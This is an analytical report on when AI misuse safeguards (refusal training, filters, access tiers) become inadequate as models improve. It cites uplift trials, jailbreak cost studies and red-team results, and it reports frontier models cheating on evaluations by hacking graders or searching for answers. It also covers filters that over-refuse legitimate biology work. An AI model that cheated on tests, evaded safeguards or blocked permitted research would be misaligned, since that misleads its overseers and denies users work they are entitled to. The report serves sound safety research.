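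These studies did not test hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or teacher. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

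Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 76 people without it, 5 (6.6%) did. The difference is well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759).

The trial's designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

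So AI might have doubled the novices' chances without the trial showing it clearly. But a laboratory gain as large as the 4.7-fold gain in planning fits the data poorly. Success at the core tasks was so rare that odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so 4.7 can be compared with the trial's interval, and it lies far above the top. A developer who judged a biology filter by the planning study would therefore expect it to become inadequate with an earlier, weaker model than a developer who judged it by the trial would.

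Some people took the trial as evidence that novices are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which text cannot easily teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another part of the explanation. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on how novices chose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and the right method of joining them, a step that needs no manual skill.

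According to the trial's records, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials ordered the correct ones, but many had ordered several fragments at once. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the bench, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able, so the other participants might have done worse even with the right fragments.

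The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. Bad advice becomes less of an obstacle as models improve. If poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, better text would have helped little, and a filter's expiry level might have been far off. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models, but a poor guide to how much a novice could do with today's.

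Current models have gaps in laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point of decision and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. When given one-sentence hints, however, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist can supply such a hint but a novice usually can't, so the same model may help the biologist much more.

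Trials also take too long to guide individual releases. The METR essay, by a co-author of the trial, notes that companies released four frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology benchmarks, but occupied four people for more than a year. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. Trials for the upper biology thresholds, which concern expert teams and novel weapons, would be even harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

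### Four scales for capability

An expiry level needs a scale, and each of the four main candidates leaves out something that matters for safeguards.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to apply. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Developers know the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it doesn't distinguish skill in biology from skill in poetry, and it leaves out the computing power that people use on the model after training. Developers also learn to get more from each operation, and AISI notes that the cost of building a system of any fixed capability has fallen quickly. A filter that is adequate for today's models trained with 10²⁶ operations may therefore not be adequate for next year's models trained with the same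 number.

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. A prominent example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It is useful for following general trends, but one number hides differences between fields. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone guarding against cyberattacks would care more about the software score.

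A model's score can also change when the model itself has not. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points above Lee's figure, presumably because Epoch recalculates the index as results come in. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Of eight benchmarks that Epoch had recently reviewed, it verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

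*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) then tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index. An index score is therefore an uncertain guide to what people could do with a model in practice.

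A third scale, METR's "time horizon", is based on how long tasks take a person. It is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Non-specialists can understand the result, and it allows rough predictions about untested tasks. But it measures the length of tasks rather than their danger, and most of the evidence comes from software and cyber tasks. A model that can finish a two-day programming task may still choose the wrong DNA fragment. A METR (2026) review of capability metrics adds that some comparisons with people become uninformative once models do better than people at every level of spending.

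Domain tests measure the dangerous skill, or something close to it, so they are the best starting point for an expiry level, but they become less informative as models improve. Newer tests are moving from knowledge towards judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because figures chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of daily work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test in which the model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it must modify the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These are still computer tests, and only a trial can establish how much a model with a given score helps the person using it.

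The METR review also describes measuring how much someone must spend to reach a fixed score, which suits safeguards particularly well. For example, a developer that aims to stop a lone graduate could check whether the dangerous result costs more than that person can pay. The answer would change as computing gets cheaper, even if no one released a new model.

### One model, several measured levels

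A model's score on any of these tests depends on how much computing power it may use on each task, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared models' results under different token budgets. It measured the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

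AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so using the larger budget raises the measured horizon as much as 13 months of progress at that rate. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A tester who always used the small budget would therefore underestimate current models and expect more capable ones later than they will arrive.

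The effect varies by field. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. When a model advises on laboratory work, results such as whether cells survived may not be available for days. The token budget may therefore matter less for an expiry level in biology than for one in cyberattacks, though AISI did not test dangerous biology in this study.

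Better agent software, the instructions and tools that developers build around a model, has a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. AISI also found that, on a public software benchmark, new models with basic software had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agents. A developer might therefore test a model at release and find its safeguards adequate, but a few months later outsiders could make the model too capable for those safeguards without altering its weights.

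Small budgets and basic software make models look weaker than they are, whereas cheating can make them look stronger. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task does not or should not permit, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that runs the test. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between how capable models were and how often they cheated. Asking the models was little help, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

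A model that cheats on a misuse test is hard to score. If it breaks into the grading system, it has shown real hacking skill, and a criminal wouldn't care that it broke the rules. But a real target has no file of correct answers to steal, so the success may be weak evidence that the model can do the task the testers meant to measure.

The way cheating is scored can decide whether a model exceeds a safeguard's expiry level. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks as 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the affected attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a developer had set the expiry level at 24 hours, the model would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. Even under the first rule, the 95% interval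 ran from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour level.

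## When do refusal training and filters stop being enough?

Attackers use jailbreaks to get past refusal training and filters. Testers measure how hard a jailbreak is in hours of expert work, dollars or failed attempts. By these measures the best safeguards have improved greatly since 2024, although two leading models could still be jailbroken for less than $300 in July 2026. The capability level at which these safeguards stop being enough also depends on how the difficulty changes as models and attackers become more capable, and on whether developers can keep up without blocking too much legitimate work.

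### What refusal training leaves in the model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo the training with little effort. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) call this kind of safety training "shallow". They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models, which they wanted to use as attackers, by retraining each on about 1,500 harmful examples. The models kept their general abilities.

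Most users of a closed model cannot retrain it freely, but a jailbreak can have much the same effect for the length of a conversation. The universal jailbreaks AISI found produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Earlier jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) cites newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. A successful jailbreak of a current model is therefore more dangerous than one of an earlier model, because the model is more capable and the jailbreak degrades its answers less.

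A filter gives the developer a second chance to catch a harmful exchange. Suppose refusal training lets through 1 in 10 harmful requests and the filter misses 1 in 10. If the two fail independently, 1 harmful request in 100 gets through. Attackers look for requests that defeat both, so the true figure probably lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

A filter on the model's output also has better evidence, because an attacker can word a request innocently, but a useful answer has to contain dangerous instructions. Some developers also screen the model's reasoning before it answers. Timm and colleagues think this could be more robust than screening the answer alone, because the reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style.

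OpenAI combines refusals and filters with a later review of conversations to find and stop abusive users. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring takes in more context. That can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations that each look harmless alone.

### From ten minutes to six or seven hours

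AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, for biological misuse. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for the first in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours and required a new method.

Several companies had added layers of protection over this period by training models to reason about safety rules before answering, monitoring conversations in real time, and working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. AISI named neither system, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

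Whether 7 hours is adequate depends on whom the safeguard has to stop. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness. A filter meant to stop a biology graduate working alone could therefore fail if the graduate copies someone else's jailbreak.

By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies, who leads AISI's red team (testers who play the part of attackers), said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Some filters cover only one category of misuse. Biology may also be easier to defend than fields where harmful and harmless requests look more alike.

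AISI's newer figure comes from a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

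The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The reporter watched four AISI experts use a custom program to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed model until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

The six hours for cyberattacks and the seven for biology come from different fields and possibly different companies, so they don't form a trend. Even if the effort needed had stayed the same, the risk would have risen as the models became more capable.

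### The price of a universal jailbreak

The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model depends on the experts' skill. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, designed a test that runs the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

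The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the testers first tried each attack on 8 requests in an area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

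| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 2%. The expert mostly targeted the same weak areas as the random search, but more heavily. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither approach produced a universal jailbreak.

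The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks alone. Someone who wanted just one jailbreak and needed to be sure it was reliable would pay more. Timm and colleagues estimate that cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area and excluding biology. These estimates all assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

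The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 on average to find one that worked. The true cost could be far higher, and the set from which the attacks were drawn may contain no universal jailbreak.

Biology was the best-defended area. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks found 10 on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A single capability level at which Grok's safeguards stop being adequate would therefore mean little, and a developer would need to set a separate level for each area, such as biology or explosives.

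The zeros for biology are also less certain than they look. FAR.AI used automated graders to decide whether an attack had worked, and when people checked a sample of the answers, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third of successes on every attack, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The graders cannot have missed that share on every attack, since 10 attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach 75%. The fall from 10 to 0 is probably a real improvement, but the test may have overlooked some jailbreaks that work.

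FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, which AISI's experts had broken in six hours that spring. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but experts who can learn from each failure are also a harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

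*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested two of the models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and a panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall averages would suggest. The two studies' findings are compatible because an attack that succeeds on a few requests is not a universal jailbreak.

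### Why passing a minimum standard is not enough

FAR.AI based a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on its test. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. More than one company already uses the necessary defences, and descriptions of them are public, so a model that fails the standard could have been made harder to break.

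FAR.AI stresses that a model that passes could still be unsafe. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate or how much they would help someone cause harm. The standard also does not get stricter for more dangerous models.

The Minimal Standard is close to the parity standard described earlier, and FAR.AI plans to update it as attacks and defences improve. It can help a government decide which models to avoid buying today, but it doesn't give the capability level at which the safeguards on models that pass would stop being adequate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models become more capable.

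This uncertainty contributed to a dispute in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. According to *Adversarial Tales*, a commentary by the security company F5, Anthropic argued that a model should not be recalled over a narrow jailbreak of a kind that affects every model in use. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic then added a filter that hands suspicious cyber requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags some legitimate programming. When FAR.AI tested models a month later, Fable 5 was among the best protected against universal jailbreaks. It would still have been inadequate, like every other model, if the standard were that no one could find any way through.

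### How often single attempts succeed

Universal jailbreaks are the most serious failures, but an attacker can also keep trying until a model answers a particular question. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The figures below are from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
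| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts succeed independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 2.9%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts and a 95% chance within about 100. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who has found a weakness can use it again and some questions may never get an answer. Still, a seemingly low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a patient attacker if nobody is watching for repeated attempts.

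Success rates this low slow down anyone who needs many answers. At 2.9%, getting 50 answers would take about 1,700 attempts, which gives the developer many chances to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak removes most of those failures, which makes the attacker harder to spot and makes the jailbreak far more valuable to them than a single lucky answer.

Success rates also depend on the form of the attack. Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation in its report *Proprietary Problems*. The success rate was higher in conversations, rising from about 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4. A developer who had tested only single messages would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five or more. These tests included mild harms such as profanity, so the rates for weapons could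 be quite different.

In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### When attackers gain stronger models

Panfilov and colleagues tested how the success of a jailbreak depends on the capabilities of the attacking and target models. They set AI attackers against AI targets in more than 600 pairings, using four automated methods and 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Attackers had up to 25 tries per request. The researchers measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

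More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. More capable targets were also harder to break. Success declined slowly as a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell sharply once the target scored higher.

To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted each percentage *p* to its "logit", ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For the median target, the relationship was:

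logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The table applies this formula to a target that scores 85% and never changes.

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 62% | 5% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

If the best model available to attackers scores 62% when the target is released, about 1 harmful request in 20 succeeds. Once attackers have a model as capable as the target, nearly 1 in 3 succeeds, even though the target is no weaker than at release. Tests run at release may therefore measure refusal training when it is most effective.

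Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months, according to AISI's figures. If the same holds for writing jailbreaks, a closed model loses most of its advantage over the open models that could be used to attack it within a few months. Some attackers may not have to wait that long, because someone who can jailbreak a weakly protected closed model for a few hundred dollars could try to use it against a better-protected one.

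Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. This is a trigger in the Dutch sense, but it depends on the attackers' capability, so a developer that monitored only its own models would miss it.

The exact percentages are a poor guide to today's systems because the study used models from 2025 and earlier, and most of the targets were open models that relied mainly on refusal training. An attacker trained to write jailbreaks might do much better than its exam score suggests. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than with its scores in natural science and mathematics. This may be because jailbreaking resembles persuasion, though the study could not establish the cause. A free model could therefore be a dangerous attacker even if it is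 poor at biology.

Four early Llama models, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, resisted much stronger attackers than the formula predicts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta trained one of them specifically against jailbreaks. The other three had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. So extra training can raise the capability level at which a safeguard stops being adequate, though in some cases it makes the model less useful. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so developers shouldn't assume that more capable models will be harder to attack.

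The study also forecasts that people will become worse at jailbreaking models as the models become more capable than they are. In November 2026, a quarter of Gray Swan's competitors could still break a model, although some may have had help from AI. AISI's experts need longer to jailbreak models than they did in 2024, which fits the forecast, but AISI attributes this mainly to companies' work on safeguards.

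### When the model outgrows its filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's early results for dedicated filters, which were trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions. A later version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

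Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. The following month, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Many hours of failed attacks are good evidence that a filter resists the methods testers used, but a new method can make it much easier to break.

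A filter has to use little compute because it checks every exchange, so it is often a smaller and less capable model than the one it guards. If the larger model can follow something that the filter cannot, the filter may classify a harmful exchange as harmless. AISI gives this as a reason why a more capable model could be easier to misuse if its defences did not also improve, but has not published figures on how often filters fail this way.

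*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a paper from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, offers some indirect evidence. It compares 61 routine research tasks with 46 tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Refusals depended more on a task's wording than on its biology. Models might refuse a harmless task because it mentioned pathogens, but could miss a hazard hidden in a file describing a protein's structure.

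This could become a bigger problem as AI agents take over more laboratory analysis. A dangerous request in a conversation usually contains words that a filter can recognise. When an agent works through data files, the danger may lie in a sequence or structure that only a specialist or a very capable model could interpret. A filter that is adequate for conversations might therefore stop being adequate for agents at a lower capability level, even when both use the same model.

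Developers can narrow the gap in two ways. A two-stage system makes it practical to use a much more capable second filter, because that filter checks only a small share of exchanges. Developers can also use probes, which read the guarded model's internal activity. Timm and colleagues consider probes often harder to evade because they draw on the model's internal representation of its answer. Probes might therefore stay useful as models improve, although developers have to retrain and retest them for each new model.

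### Blocking too much legitimate work

A filter can fail by refusing too often. In LatchBio's tests of 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. For some research tasks, then, these safeguards were blocking legitimate work while also letting hazardous work through.

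Filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could respond, and the model refused another 4%. When LatchBio asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. More reasoning raised the rejection rate slightly, but the agents still accepted at least four in five.

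The results are much milder on simpler questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. Many models answered all 144 harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous topics. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100% on the questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public.

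The two benchmarks probably differ because LatchBio tested detailed research work, much of it involving pathogens, while SecureBio's harmless questions included more general biology. A filter that hardly ever refuses a student may refuse a virologist every day, and averages over all users hide this difference. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all traffic and one exchange in a thousand concerns pathogen research, the refusals could cover half of that research and still look negligible overall. A filter's objective should therefore include a limit on false refusals among the people whose work most resembles misuse.

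Higher capability can lead directly to more refusals. According to bede.im, when Claude Opus 5.5 refused the laboratory question that Opus 5 had answered, Anthropic explained in a notice that the model was more capable and had "stronger safeguards as a result". The biologist who asked the question also found the safeguards erratic. In one week, Claude refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

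An invented example shows how a filter could have an expiry level, meaning a model capability level at which it stops being adequate. Suppose the filter misses 8% of dangerous requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones, and the developer can halve the misses only by doubling the false refusals. If each new model doubles the harm that a missed request can do, the developer must halve the misses each time to keep the risk constant, which doubles the false refusals.

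| Model | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 8% | 1% |
| First successor | 4% | 2% |
| Second successor | 2% | 4% |
| Third successor | 1% | 8% |

If the developer has promised to refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests, the filter will break that promise when it is used with the third successor model. This happens even though the filter catches more dangerous requests at that point than it did with any earlier model.

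A better filter can delay the point at which these safeguards stop being enough. In the three months SecureBio spent finishing its study, Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro that increased its refusals of dangerous questions by almost 30% without increasing its refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, Astra's refusal rate for harmless test requests doubled to 2.2%. OpenAI also warned that its new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cyberattacks.

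The right response to some requests depends on who is asking, which even a perfect reading of the conversation may not reveal, because a virologist and a would-be attacker can type the same words. SecureBio classes 149 of its questions as research that could do both good and harm, and thinks models should answer them for verified researchers but not for the general public.

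## When do access controls stop being enough?

Access controls let a developer answer a virologist's question and refuse the same question from a stranger. They stop being enough once AI makes it easy to pass as an approved user, take over an approved user's account, or build a copy of whatever the developer is withholding.

### Five forms of access control

Developers use five main forms of access control, often together. An identity check confirms that the user is a real person or organisation. A vetted user list admits only people whose work the developer has looked into. Access tiers reserve the more dangerous capabilities for better-vetted users. A staged release gives a model to a small group first and to others later. Developers of specialised scientific tools may publish a paper but withhold the code, the training data or the weights.

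| Form | What it assumes | AI capability that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Documents and faces are hard to fake | Producing convincing forgeries |
| Vetted user list | Approved users are honest and keep control of their accounts | Hijacking accounts, or inventing a company with a credible record |
| Tiers | The capabilities open to a lower tier are not very dangerous | Any advance that makes lower-tier work dangerous |
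| Staged release | The developer can improve its safeguards before others have the capability | Rivals and free models catching up |
| Withholding a tool | Outsiders cannot rebuild it | Designing, programming and training a copy |

In one test, which covers the first row, AISI asks an agent to generate a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up identity document, good enough to fool a simple identity check. A phone call to the applicant's employer is harder to fake, so the capability level at which an identity check stops being adequate depends on how thorough the check is.

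### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. About 40 organisations got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and Anthropic later added about 150 more. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

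On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, whose filters redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which went first to the Glasswing partners, does not have the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists, who would get the model with the cyber filters but without the biology filters.

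Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for this kind of model. Restricting access had given the company time to build better filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

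The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An attacker who wants the model's full cyber abilities can either jailbreak Fable or get hold of a Mythos account, and will presumably try whichever is easier. Better filters on Fable therefore make Mythos accounts more attractive to steal.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, whose terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

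| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
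| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Also evidence of a security record, such as an accreditation or test reports | Also authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must attest to security measures that become stricter with each tier, such as background checks and company-controlled devices for Red Team Access. The checks on organisations therefore rely heavily on applicants describing their own security truthfully, though Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules.

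Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence, or that might pass the capabilities on or be forced to grant others access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can narrow or withdraw access later.

### OpenAI's vetted access for cyber work

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, OpenAI added tiers with stricter verification. Users in the highest tier could access GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios contrasted OpenAI's attempt to reach many defenders with Anthropic's approach of working with a much smaller group.

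The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers advanced security assessments. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, cybersecurity skills and planned work. It forbids users from sharing or selling their access, and from testing systems without authorisation.

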